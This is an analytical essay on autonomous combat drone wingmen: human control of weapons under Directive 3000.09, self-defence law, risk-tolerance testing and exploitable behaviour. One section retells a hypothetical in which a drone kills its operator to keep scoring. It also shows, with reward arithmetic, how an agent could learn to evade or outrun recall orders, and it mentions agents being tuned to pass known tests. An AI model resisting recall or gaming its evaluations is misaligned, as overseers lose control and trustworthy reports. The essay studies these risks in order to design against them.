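An article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that aircrews trust each other and their aircraft because both behave in a "predictable, consistent, and effective manner". It says autonomous wingmen should earn trust in the same way, by passing increasingly difficult tests, completing checks before each flight and meeting standards comparable to those for human aviators. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, similarly wants pilots to be able to depend on CCAs and control them in a chaotic battle (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*).

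The two sides agree on several points. The Naval Institute article also calls for agents that can adapt to situations they haven't seen before, and for aviators to know which conditions make an agent's decisions less reliable. Search's map of reliability would provide that information. The article recommends that pilots train with autonomous aircraft early and that squadrons have specialists who can explain an agent's decisions. Search, too, raises the concern that the programme depends on a small group of experts.

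They differ more clearly over what an approval should cover. The article proposes tying each agent's qualification to particular software, aircraft and missions, just as a pilot qualified on the F/A-18 may not fly a P-8 patrol aircraft without further qualification. Search wants guidance that follows the agent from one aircraft to another, so that the Air Force doesn't have to amend every aircraft's manual after each software change. His system would be faster, but his own warnings about sensor data weaken the case for carrying an approval over unchanged, because the same agent may be reliable with one aircraft's sensors and poor with another's. A shared manual could define the tasks and tests, but each type of aircraft would still have to pass them.

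The override calculation suggests that an agent's freedom to improvise is most useful farther from crewed aircraft. If a fault near a crewed fighter carries a loss of 20, the pilot should override every surprise there, so improvising gains the agent nothing and adds to the pilot's work. Near the fighter, the agent should keep to distances and manoeuvres that the pilot already knows. Farther away, where a fault carries a loss of 3, the pilot should let a surprise continue, which gives the agent's unusual solution a chance to work.

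## Self-defence, weapons authority and an aircraft that protects itself

Air forces treat a drone's decision to fire differently from its decision to turn, even when both are meant to save the drone, because a pilot can override a bad turn with little harm but nobody can undo a missile strike.

### Four ways to survive an attack

A drone under attack can leave, manoeuvre, jam or decoy the weapon coming towards it, or shoot at the attacker.

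| Action | Main harm if the agent is wrong | Can a human decide in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | The task fails and the crewed fighter may be exposed | Often |
| Manoeuvre | A collision or a lost position | Rarely |
| Jam or decoy | Interference with friendly or civilian equipment | Sometimes, or in advance |
| Shoot | The death of people who posed no threat | Sometimes |

A missile ten miles away, flying at 4,000 feet per second, will arrive in about 13 seconds. If the drone needs ten seconds to get an answer from the pilot, it has about three seconds left to turn. It makes sense to let the software manoeuvre without asking, because a needless turn does little harm as long as the safety filter keeps the drone clear of the ground and other aircraft.

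Leaving is usually less urgent, and the pilot may depend on the drone staying, so the pilot has good reason to want a say in whether it leaves. Before take-off, a commander can approve jamming for a particular area and type of threat.

Self-preservation matters most when the agent can shoot, because an agent that shoots to protect itself can kill the crew of an aircraft that was never going to attack. With the other three actions, too much self-protection mainly wastes missions and leaves teammates exposed.

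### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

Under the directive, the design of these weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human to approve each shot. CNAS (2023), an American think tank, points out that the 2023 revision kept the wording on human judgment, which has been central to the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping the ambiguities of the 2012 text.

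A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though software may track them, rank them and time the shot. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input, even if an operator can stop it. An operator may select a group, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, but a whole model of aircraft is too broad. A CCA ordered to attack four jets that its pilot has picked out is therefore semi-autonomous, while one ordered to attack any jet of that type is autonomous.

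Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get more input from the operator. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms requires a new review, so installing another company's agent in an armed autonomous CCA could require one.

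Some defensive weapons don't need this senior review, although the rules on human judgement, testing and legal review still apply:

- Weapons that defend crewed aircraft, ships or bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if an operator supervises them and they engage only materiel (military equipment).
- Weapons that defend deployed drones, under the same two conditions.
- Systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which would include many jammers.

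The exemption for defending drones was new in 2023. Oddly, it is looser than the one for crewed aircraft, because it isn't limited to sudden or overwhelming attacks. The directive leaves the definition of materiel to a separate dictionary. An incoming missile clearly counts as materiel, but the directive does not specify whether a fighter with a pilot inside does.

The more practical limit is the supervision requirement, under which the operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A drone that has lost its radio link has no operator who can do that, so it probably could not meet this requirement.

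Under the directive, minimising failures does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Commanders still have to decide how much risk of a wrong attack they will accept.

### Changes made and proposed in 2025 and 2026

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Congress has since passed a law on notification of such waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

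A larger change may come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September, and notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning people can monitor them and take corrective action, but it doesn't specify what the updated directive should say about human judgement.

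CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole chain of software that leads to an attack. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Tan prefers to update the existing definitions. A Senate panel approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

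Military doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. In the guidance, the Pentagon foresees systems in which AI starts actions while humans monitor them, and suggests that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

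The offices that oversee these rules are short of staff. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI. However, 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division responsible had filled three of its ten authorised positions.

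### What officials have said about weapon release

After flying in the X-62A in May 2024, Frank Kendall told the Associated Press that there would always be human oversight when such aircraft used weapons. That could mean a person must approve each shot, or only that a person can stop one. Search describes a clearer limit, though it is his own view as a test pilot and not official policy. He expects that an agent could one day run a CCA's whole flight "except for target selection and weapon employment".

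Pentagon statements about AI in general go further than Directive 3000.09. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published by NOTUS, quotes an official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't use that phrase, and it includes a process for approving weapons that select their own targets. Another official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both statements may accurately describe current practice, but the Pentagon could change a practice more easily than a written prohibition.

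Outsiders can't easily check how the rules apply to a particular aircraft. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through the senior review.

British policy is similar. In its 2022 paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like "appropriate levels of human judgment", this wording allows different amounts of control in different situations.

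In *Artificial Intelligence*, published in the journal of a NATO-affiliated air power centre, the Spanish officer Ichaso Franco (2022) considers the same question for AI aboard crewed fighters. He suggests that software might take control from the pilot when survival requires it, much as existing flight controls prevent some dangerous manoeuvres. He finds it hard to imagine a pilot riding as a passenger while the software fires missiles without permission. His view isn't NATO policy, but he sensibly distinguishes between moving an aircraft to safety and using its weapons.

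### Can a state use force to defend an empty aircraft?

This question matters more in peacetime, when a drone on patrol may meet a foreign fighter that comes too close. During a war, the law of armed conflict generally allows one side to attack the other's military aircraft, whether or not they are threatening anyone, so a CCA's commander would not need to claim self-defence.

Any right of self-defence belongs to a person, a military unit or a state, not to the drone itself. Lawyers disagree about which of these rights covers an aircraft with nobody aboard.

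The United States takes the broadest view of self-defence. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2005 standing rules of engagement, commanders have the right and the duty to defend their units against a hostile act or a show of hostile intent. A hostile act includes force against American forces or designated property, so the rules can apply even when no life is at risk. The United States also holds that any unlawful use of force, however small, can trigger a state's right of self-defence.

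The International Court of Justice has set a higher threshold for self-defence. Its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States* distinguished the gravest uses of force, which count as armed attacks and permit self-defence, from lesser ones. Under that test, shooting down one drone might justify a protest or sanctions but not force. However, in the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the court did not rule out that mining a single warship could be enough, though a warship has a crew and so is only partly comparable to a drone. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression supports the broader view, since it includes attacks on another state's air forces and doesn't mention whether anyone is aboard.

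Rules based on personal self-defence are the narrowest. Card Alpha, which British soldiers carried on some peacetime duties, allowed them to open fire on a person only to prevent a danger to life. On that reasoning, a drone could not shoot down a crewed fighter merely to save itself, but it could destroy an incoming missile, because doing so would kill nobody.

All three views allow more force if losing the drone would put people in danger. A CCA shielding an F-22 from attack is protecting the F-22's pilot, and the law on defending others is much more settled than the law on defending equipment.

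Any force used in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. The defender may use the force needed to stop the attack, even if the two sides' losses are unequal. But if the drone can turn away, shooting may not be necessary, and the drone can often try that first because it has no pilot to lose.

States have been cautious in practice. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone that cost more than $100 million. The two countries disagreed over whether it was in international or Iranian airspace. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike after hearing that it might kill 150 people, which he said was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. In March 2023 the United States lost an MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea after a Russian fighter collided with it, and responded with a protest.

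These cases show restraint but don't settle the law, because a government can hold back for political reasons while believing it has a right to use force. The 2019 strike would also have come after the attack was over, which is harder to justify as self-defence than stopping an attack in progress.

American forces have been more willing to use force against drones. In October 2023 an American F-16 shot down an armed Turkish drone that had come within about half a kilometre of American troops in Syria. Both the possible danger to the troops and the absence of anyone aboard the drone favoured shooting.

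The most defensible peacetime rule would let a CCA destroy an incoming missile to save itself, but require a human decision before it fires at an aircraft that may have people inside. Some drones would be lost under this rule, but it would prevent the loss of a machine from starting a war in which many people die.

### Arkin's argument for a machine that can hold fire

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, sees the lack of a pilot as a moral advantage. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that a robot doesn't need self-preservation as its main drive, or perhaps at all. Where a frightened soldier may shoot first at someone who might be an enemy, a robot can wait until it is more certain, because losing the robot is acceptable if it prevents a wrongful killing.

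Arkin claims only that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than people do, not that they would be perfect. He also designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against the law and the rules of engagement. It resembles a safety filter but is far harder to build, because a civilian is much harder to define in code than an altitude.

A simple calculation supports part of his argument. Suppose that an unidentified aircraft approaches, and that firing would certainly stop an attack. Let p be the chance that the aircraft is about to attack, v the weight given to what the attack would destroy, and k the weight given to killing a crew that posed no threat. An agent that compares these losses fires when:

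p > k ÷ (k + v)

The table sets k at 100 successful missions, the same weight that the introduction gave to losing a crewed teammate.

| What the attack would destroy | v | Certainty needed before firing |
|---|---|---|
| A drone with a low weight | 0.5 | 99.5% |
| A drone that its makers value highly | 3 | 97.1% |
| A drone with weights copied from a crewed fighter | 100 | 50% |
| A crewed fighter beside the drone | 100 | 50% |

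As Arkin argues, a drone that gives little weight to its own survival should hold fire unless it is almost certain of its target. But this advantage disappears when the drone is guarding a crewed aircraft, because its design then gives it a strong reason to shoot early to protect the crew. Since collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) exist largely to protect crewed fighters, this seriously limits his argument.

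The price of the drone matters less in this example, but raising the weight the agent gives it from 0.5 to 3 still increases the chance of error the agent will accept from 0.5 to 2.9 percent. A machine won't necessarily give that price a low weight, since its makers or its training may lead it to give a high one.

No air force should accept a 50 percent threshold for firing at an unidentified aircraft. Designers could require the same minimum certainty before the drone fires, whatever it is protecting, or leave the decision to a human. A fixed minimum would preserve Arkin's restraint but would sometimes leave the pilot undefended.

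Restraint also depends on the agent recognising its own uncertainty. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the British board of inquiry, the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the soldiers fired in self-defence. The danger to themselves gave them a reason to fire quickly, which fits Arkin's account of human error. But a battery with no soldiers could have made the same mistake if its software had assigned high confidence to the wrong classification.

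In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch accepted that robots would not act out of fear or anger, but objected that they would also lack the compassion that can stop people from killing. This is a strong objection to using machines against people on the ground, but a weaker one in a fight between aircraft miles apart, where compassion has less chance to affect the result.

A remote human operator is also safe from the attacker and can hold fire for the same reason as Arkin's robot. His argument therefore supports taking people out of the aircraft more than it supports letting software decide when to shoot. However, a CCA may be better able to hold fire than its own supervisor, who may be sitting in a fighter under attack.

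### Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In his story, a simulated drone earned points for destroying air-defence missiles, but a human operator could forbid an attack. The drone killed the operator because the operator was keeping it from earning points. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

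News organisations reported this as a real simulation. The Air Force denied running one, and Hamilton told the society that he "misspoke". He said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military and that the Air Force had never run it, though he considered the outcome plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of what any drone has done.

The reasoning behind the story is still sound in a less dramatic form. An agent can learn to avoid orders without resenting its operator if training rewards flights on which the orders don't arrive.

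### Why recall can become a cost

In an invented example, an agent earns one point for completing its task and nothing if the pilot recalls it. The pilot recalls it on 20 percent of flights, and it completes the task on 60 percent of the rest. If it always obeys, its average score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Flying behind a ridge would reduce its chance of success to 55 percent but would also block the radio, so no recall could reach it. Its average score would then be 0.55, so training would push it to fly behind the ridge.

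Scoring an agent on survival doesn't necessarily solve this. An agent that loses points only when the aircraft is destroyed will usually do well by returning to base. But if it earns points for every second in the air, landing stops it from earning more. It could also score better by refusing a recall if the route back is more dangerous than its current position.

Penalising the unwanted behaviour helps only if the designers think of every version. A penalty of 0.1 for blocking the radio would reduce the ridge route's average to 0.45, below the 0.48 for obeying. But if the agent could average 0.50 by rushing the task before a recall could arrive, it would learn to do that instead. Hamilton's story has the same pattern, with the tower replacing the operator as the target.

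Designers can instead compensate the agent for a recall. If a recalled flight earns 0.6 points, the average it would have earned by continuing, obeying scores 0.6 overall and the ridge has no advantage. The amount has to be right, because an agent that earned a full point for each recall would score best by provoking recalls. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out another weakness of this approach, which is that an agent indifferent to being stopped has no reason to keep the stopping mechanism working.

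*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) takes the related approach of keeping interruptions from changing what the agent learns about its task. Orseau and Armstrong show that Q-learning, a common learning method, already has this property under certain conditions, and that others can be modified to have it.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues propose making the agent uncertain about what its operator values. Suppose the agent calculates a 70 percent chance that continuing is worth 10 points and a 30 percent chance that it would do 20 points of harm. Continuing has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. If the operator can tell the difference and will stop the harmful cases, allowing a recall has an expected value of 7, because the operator's decision gives the agent useful information. This advantage shrinks if the operator often makes mistakes,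 and an agent that is certain it is right gains nothing by allowing a recall.

Keeping recall out of the agent's control is the most dependable protection for an aircraft. Separate software can receive the recall command, disconnect the agent and fly the drone home or hand it to a human. This fits the directive's requirement that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Engineers can also keep the agent from using weapons or changing the radio's settings. But the agent can still affect the link by where it flies, so engineers also have to train it without rewarding loss of contact.

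The drone also has to check that a recall is genuine, because an enemy could send it home with a convincing false command. But a check that is too strict could reject a real recall from a pilot with a weak signal. Even after a genuine recall, the drone shouldn't always fly straight home, because the direct route may cross a threat or pass too close to the fighter. The command could end the task immediately and let the software choose a safe route within fixed limits, so that the drone can protect itself on the way back but not choose to stay.

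## Testing whether an aircraft's risk tolerance matches its commander's

A commander can recall a drone that is taking too much risk, but would rather know before take-off how much risk it will take. Testers can estimate this by giving the agent the same simulated choice repeatedly, making one option more dangerous each time.

### Finding the point at which an agent turns back

Suppose an agent can press on towards a threat or turn back, and pressing on adds 15 percentage points to its chance of success. Testers start with a weak threat and strengthen it until the agent stops pressing on. They run each level hundreds of times with small changes in the starting position and speed, because many trained policies do exactly the same thing whenever the situation is exactly the same. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

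| Extra chance of loss from pressing on | Runs in which the agent presses on |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 98% |
| 5 points | 88% |
| 10 points | 50% |
| 15 points | 14% |
| 20 points | 3% |

At 10 extra points of danger, the agent presses on half the time, so it treats pressing on and turning back as about equally good. By the rule for valuing an aircraft, it behaves as if the drone were worth 1.5 successful missions (15 ÷ 10). A commander who values the drone at 0.75 missions would accept 20 extra points of danger (15 ÷ 0.75). The agent almost always turns back at 20 points, so it is too cautious for that commander.

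Testers have to measure the danger and the chance of success themselves, because the agent's estimates may be wrong. They make the aircraft press on in one large set of runs and turn back in another, then count the successes and losses in each.

A second round of tests can show whether the agent weighs danger against mission success. If pressing on raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points instead of 15, an agent that values the drone at 1.5 missions should turn back when the added risk of losing the drone reaches 20 points. If it still turns back at 10, it is following something closer to a fixed limit on danger, and it will be just as cautious on a vital mission as on a routine one.

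A harder problem is that the agent may have the commander's weight of 0.75 but estimate every danger at twice its real size, which would also make it turn back at 10 points. Testers can check for overestimation by changing the kind of threat. An agent that turns back at 10 points for one kind and at 20 for all the others probably overestimates the first. If it turns back at 10 points whatever the threat, testers can't tell from its behaviour alone which explanation is right.

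The weight on a crewed teammate is much harder to measure. With a weight of 100, a short cut that adds one percentage point to the chance of success is worth at most 0.01 percentage points of added collision risk, or one extra collision in 10,000 flights. Even in 100,000 simulated flights, testers would expect only ten extra collisions at that limit, and they could easily see four or sixteen by chance. This is a good reason to protect teammates with fixed distance limits as well as the agent's own weights.

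### What published tests measure

Inverse reinforcement learning, an existing machine learning method, is a way to find a reward function that would explain a given behaviour. Engineers use it to make an agent imitate an expert, but testers could also use it to work out an agent's values from its choices. It has the same weakness as the test above, because more than one reward function can explain the same choices.

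Researchers have judged the best-documented air-combat agents in other ways, mostly by wins and losses. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) reports that its agents won 80 percent of simulated fights between two teams of ten, but that figure doesn't show how much danger the agents accepted to win. Search's training program, Tunnel, has an agent fly an F-16 through a narrow passage about 1.5 nautical miles long. It counts any flight that reaches the end without touching a wall, so an agent that nearly scrapes the wall scores the same as one that stays in the middle. Abdin's satellite-inspection study comes closer but works in the opposite direction, setting the weight on risk and then recording the results. Air forces may test for turn-back points without publishing the results.

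Selmonaj and colleagues also connected their agents to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations use, so that people can fly with or against them. This kind of set-up could help measure the commander's risk tolerance. Testers could give the commander the same series of choices as the agent and compare where each turns back, even if the commander has never thought of a drone as being worth 0.75 missions. People are inconsistent, so the commander's answer would probably be a range.

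### Why the answer may not hold in combat

In a simulator, testers know how dangerous each choice is, and the agent often receives exact data about its opponent, as Falco did in the AlphaDogfight Trials. In combat, the agent must judge the danger from its sensors. Browne and colleagues argue that autonomous aircraft can't do this reliably because of three problems, which they consider "closer to insurmountable barriers than mere technical hurdles".

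The first is perception. Autonomous vehicles still misread ordinary roads, and Browne and colleagues cite a fatal crash in which a Tesla's Autopilot did not consistently detect a lorry crossing its path. The lorry had been visible for five seconds, but the car neither braked nor steered. They also dispute the Air Force's announcement that nobody aboard the X-62A touched the controls during Frank Kendall's flight in May 2024. They say the agent was active only for set parts of the test flights, and that the aircraft could not by itself take off, set up a dogfight, end one safely or land. The Air Force corrected its press release after they asked about it.

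The second problem is a lack of combat data. The last two documented American air-to-air kills of crewed fighters were in 1999 and 2017. Simulation can produce any number of extra fights, but only with the weapons, sensors and tactics that its designers know about. Small differences in conditions can make software much less accurate. In one study that Browne and colleagues describe, the accuracy of software for detecting breast cancer fell from 93 to 70 percent when researchers moved it to another hospital, partly because of differences in lighting and photography.

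Their third problem is that they can be deceived. A few small stickers on a stop sign made an image-recognition program classify it as a speed-limit sign with more than 90 percent confidence. In another study, changes too slight for a person to notice made software misclassify military vehicles in radar images up to 64 percent of the time. Because such systems often remain confident when wrong, an agent might not become more careful when it is being deceived.

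All three problems affect the agent's estimate of the danger it faces, and a bad estimate will make the agent reckless or timid whatever its values. The table below uses invented numbers to show one agent with the commander's weight of 0.75 in four conditions. As before, pressing on is worth 15 points.

| What the agent receives | Real danger at which it turns back | Weight it appears to have |
|---|---|---|
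| Exact data | 20 points | 0.75 |
| Ordinary sensor errors | 16 points | 0.94 |
| Data that hide half the danger | 40 points | 0.375 |
| Data that exaggerate the danger 2.5 times | 8 points | 1.9 |

This agent would pass a test with exact data, although it could accept twice the danger its commander wants, or less than half of it. Testers should therefore repeat the test with realistic sensor data and an opponent who tries to deceive the agent, and report how far the turn-back point moves.

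Most of the failures that Browne and colleagues cite involve cars, image classifiers or games. These show that the problems are real, but not how large a current fighter agent's errors would be. People also misjudge danger, as the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado did. Browne and colleagues trust experienced pilots to notice when their information is unreliable, but don't measure how often pilots do.

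### Tests on real sensors and fielding in stages

Engineers have begun to test agents on real sensors. In April 2026, in a programme called HAVE HEAT, an agent flew the X-62A using an infrared sensor, which detects and tracks other aircraft by their heat, instead of the exact data supplied in the earlier dogfights. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* reports that the agent completed 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet in eight flights.

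This weakens the claim about perception but doesn't refute it. The count comes from Lockheed Martin, which made the sensor, and a number of completed intercepts isn't a success rate. Finding one T-38 is much easier than making sense of a battle with many aircraft, some of them trying to hide.

Another reply is to introduce CCAs in stages, beginning with simple tasks under close supervision, so that the pilot can supply some of the judgement the agent lacks. The Air Force had moved in this direction by late 2024, when officials wanted CCAs to stay within line-of-sight communication of the people controlling them.

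Browne and colleagues reject this "tethering" as a long-term solution. Supervising unreliable drones takes up a pilot's attention, and a fighter that controls several drones becomes a more valuable target because destroying it could also take all its drones out of the battle. They also point out that autonomy was originally meant to let drones keep working when communications fail.

Yet Browne and colleagues also propose a staged approach. They would keep highly autonomous aircraft in development until they succeed in realistic combat tests, and would buy only enough early CCAs for experiments. The disagreement is about how many aircraft to order before that evidence exists. The Air Force ordered both designs into production in June 2026, six months before they were due to join a large exercise with crewed fighters. That is more risk than Browne and colleagues would accept, although the first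 aircraft could still be useful for simple tasks if autonomy improves slowly.

### How an opponent could exploit a known tendency

Opponents, like testers, would want to know how much danger makes an agent turn back. They could then try to appear just dangerous enough to drive the drone away or, if they knew that it always pressed on, try to draw it into a bad position. Browne and colleagues give an example that requires no knowledge of the agent's weights. In 2024 Kendall said that a CCA that lost communications would return to base by default, "which takes them out of the fight". Under that rule, an opponent could send a whole group of drones home by jamming their communications.

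An agent can have such a weakness even if it nearly always wins. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, lost more than 97 percent of its games against opponents that exploited its inflexibility. Those opponents could study the program at leisure, whereas an enemy would see relatively few CCA missions unless it captured the software. But testers who use only ordinary opponents could miss a weakness like KataGo's, so they also need opponents designed to find one.

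Designers could make the agent harder to exploit by varying the level of danger at which it turns back. Suppose it normally turns back at 20 points of danger. An opponent who appears to pose 21 points will drive it away every time. If the agent instead picks a turn-back point at random between 10 and 30 before each choice, the same opponent will drive it away only 55 percent of the time.

This makes the drone harder for the pilot to predict. At 20 points of danger, the pilot can now guess what it will do no better than chance. The drone also makes more choices that the commander would reject. At 15 points, the commander would want it to press on, but it turns back a quarter of the time. These choices would be wrong by the commander's standard, so they are not the useful surprises that Search describes.

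A better compromise is to vary the behaviour between missions and tell the pilot. Before take-off, the commander could choose a turn-back point within a range that suits the mission, and the drone would keep to it for the whole flight. The pilot would know what to expect even without a radio link, while an opponent would have to work it out again each time. Separation from crewed aircraft should stay the same on every mission, since varying it would increase the danger to the pilot and do little to confuse the enemy.

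### What the US Air Force tested in 2026

The Air Force tests agents in crewed F-16s as well as in the drones. Its Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM) programme, run with DARPA, fits ordinary F-16s with equipment that lets an agent fly them. According to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026), the modified jets began flying in June 2026 and an agent first took control in July, after ground tests and simulations that began in 2024. A pilot on board monitors the agent and can take over at any time.

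VENOM gives testers several similar aircraft instead of the single X-62A. DARPA plans to use them in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which concerns long-range combat between several aircraft. Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* reports that the tests will progress from single aircraft to groups. Search writes that AIR is meant to study agents that can observe only part of the situation and that face conditions that change after training. These two difficulties are close to the first two problems that Browne and colleagues raise. DARPA (2026) announced the July flights but gave no performance figures. AIR's outgoing manager, James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

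The Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized group based at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, works out how to use the drones. In July it took YFQ-44As to nearby Creech Air Force Base for an exercise outside the usual test environment. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports that the unit flew several sorties, practised refuelling and relaunching the drones, loaded them with inert missiles and flew simulated scenarios alongside crewed aircraft. The Air Force's independent operational test centre collected data under a new, faster process. The centre's commander said such exercises could inform fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process", according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*.

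The unit also received information from Valiant Shield, a large Pacific exercise in June and July in which Boeing's MQ-28 flew with American and allied aircraft. Boeing said the information covered how to deploy and maintain the drone, according to AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise*.

*USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s left Creech at the beginning of December and flew about 1,785 miles to Florida for Emerald Flag, the first large exercise for the Air Force's CCAs. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the Experimental Operations Unit's director of operations, had said in September that the drones would join crewed fighters in a simulated offensive. He called small events like this "building blocks" from which pilots gain trust in the CCA, and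 thought those lessons would be as valuable as finding out whether the radio and the buttons work. The aircraft had only just arrived in Florida, so there were no results to judge.

The public accounts of these flights and exercises describe equipment and procedures in much more detail than the agents' choices. None gives the level of danger at which an aircraft turned back. Even an exercise designed to measure this would be limited, because nobody really shoots at the drones. Testers can record whether a drone continues, but they still have to use a model to estimate the chance that it would have been lost.

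Testers can, however, use live flights to check whether the simulator predicts the agent's choices correctly. Suppose the simulator predicts that an agent will press on in 30 of 40 live choices, but it presses on in only 20. That difference is too large to be chance. Something in the real flights, perhaps the sensor data, is making the agent more cautious than it was in the simulator, and testers should stop relying on the simulated turn-back point until they find the cause.

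### Why a software update can require new tests

A turn-back point applies to only one version of the software. Retraining the agent can change it even if the reward function stays the same, and so can changing something else in the aircraft.

Suppose a drone's threat-detection software reports twice the real danger. Its engineers notice that the agent turns back at 10 points instead of 20, so they halve its self-preservation weight from 0.75 to 0.375. It now turns back at 20 points, as the commander wants. Later, another team corrects the threat-detection software. Because the weight is still too low, the agent now presses on until the danger reaches 40 points, twice the commander's limit. Each team fixed a real fault, but only a test of the complete system would reveal the combined effect of their changes.

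Shield AI expects that the Air Force will eventually fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News' *US Air Force CCA drones fly in formation for first time*. Shield AI's software flew several CCAs together on 26 October 2026, but the company did not disclose how many or which designs.

Simulated tests could keep up with that pace. If testers kept a library of 20 kinds of choice and ran each at five levels of danger, 400 times per level, they would need 40,000 runs. With five minutes of flight per run and a simulator 100 times faster than real time, 100 computers could finish in about 20 minutes. If every turn-back point stayed within two or three points of its old value, the drone could fly the next day. A larger change would call for further tests and a warning to pilots who had learned the old behaviour.

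Live tests and tests against determined opponents take much longer, so the Air Force would have to decide which updates need them. A correction to a map display probably wouldn't, but a new policy, a new sensor or a change to how the drone estimates danger probably would, because a library built on the old simulator may not contain the situations in which the new version goes wrong. Developers could tune an agent to pass a library they have seen, so testers should keep some of the choices secret and replace them regularly.
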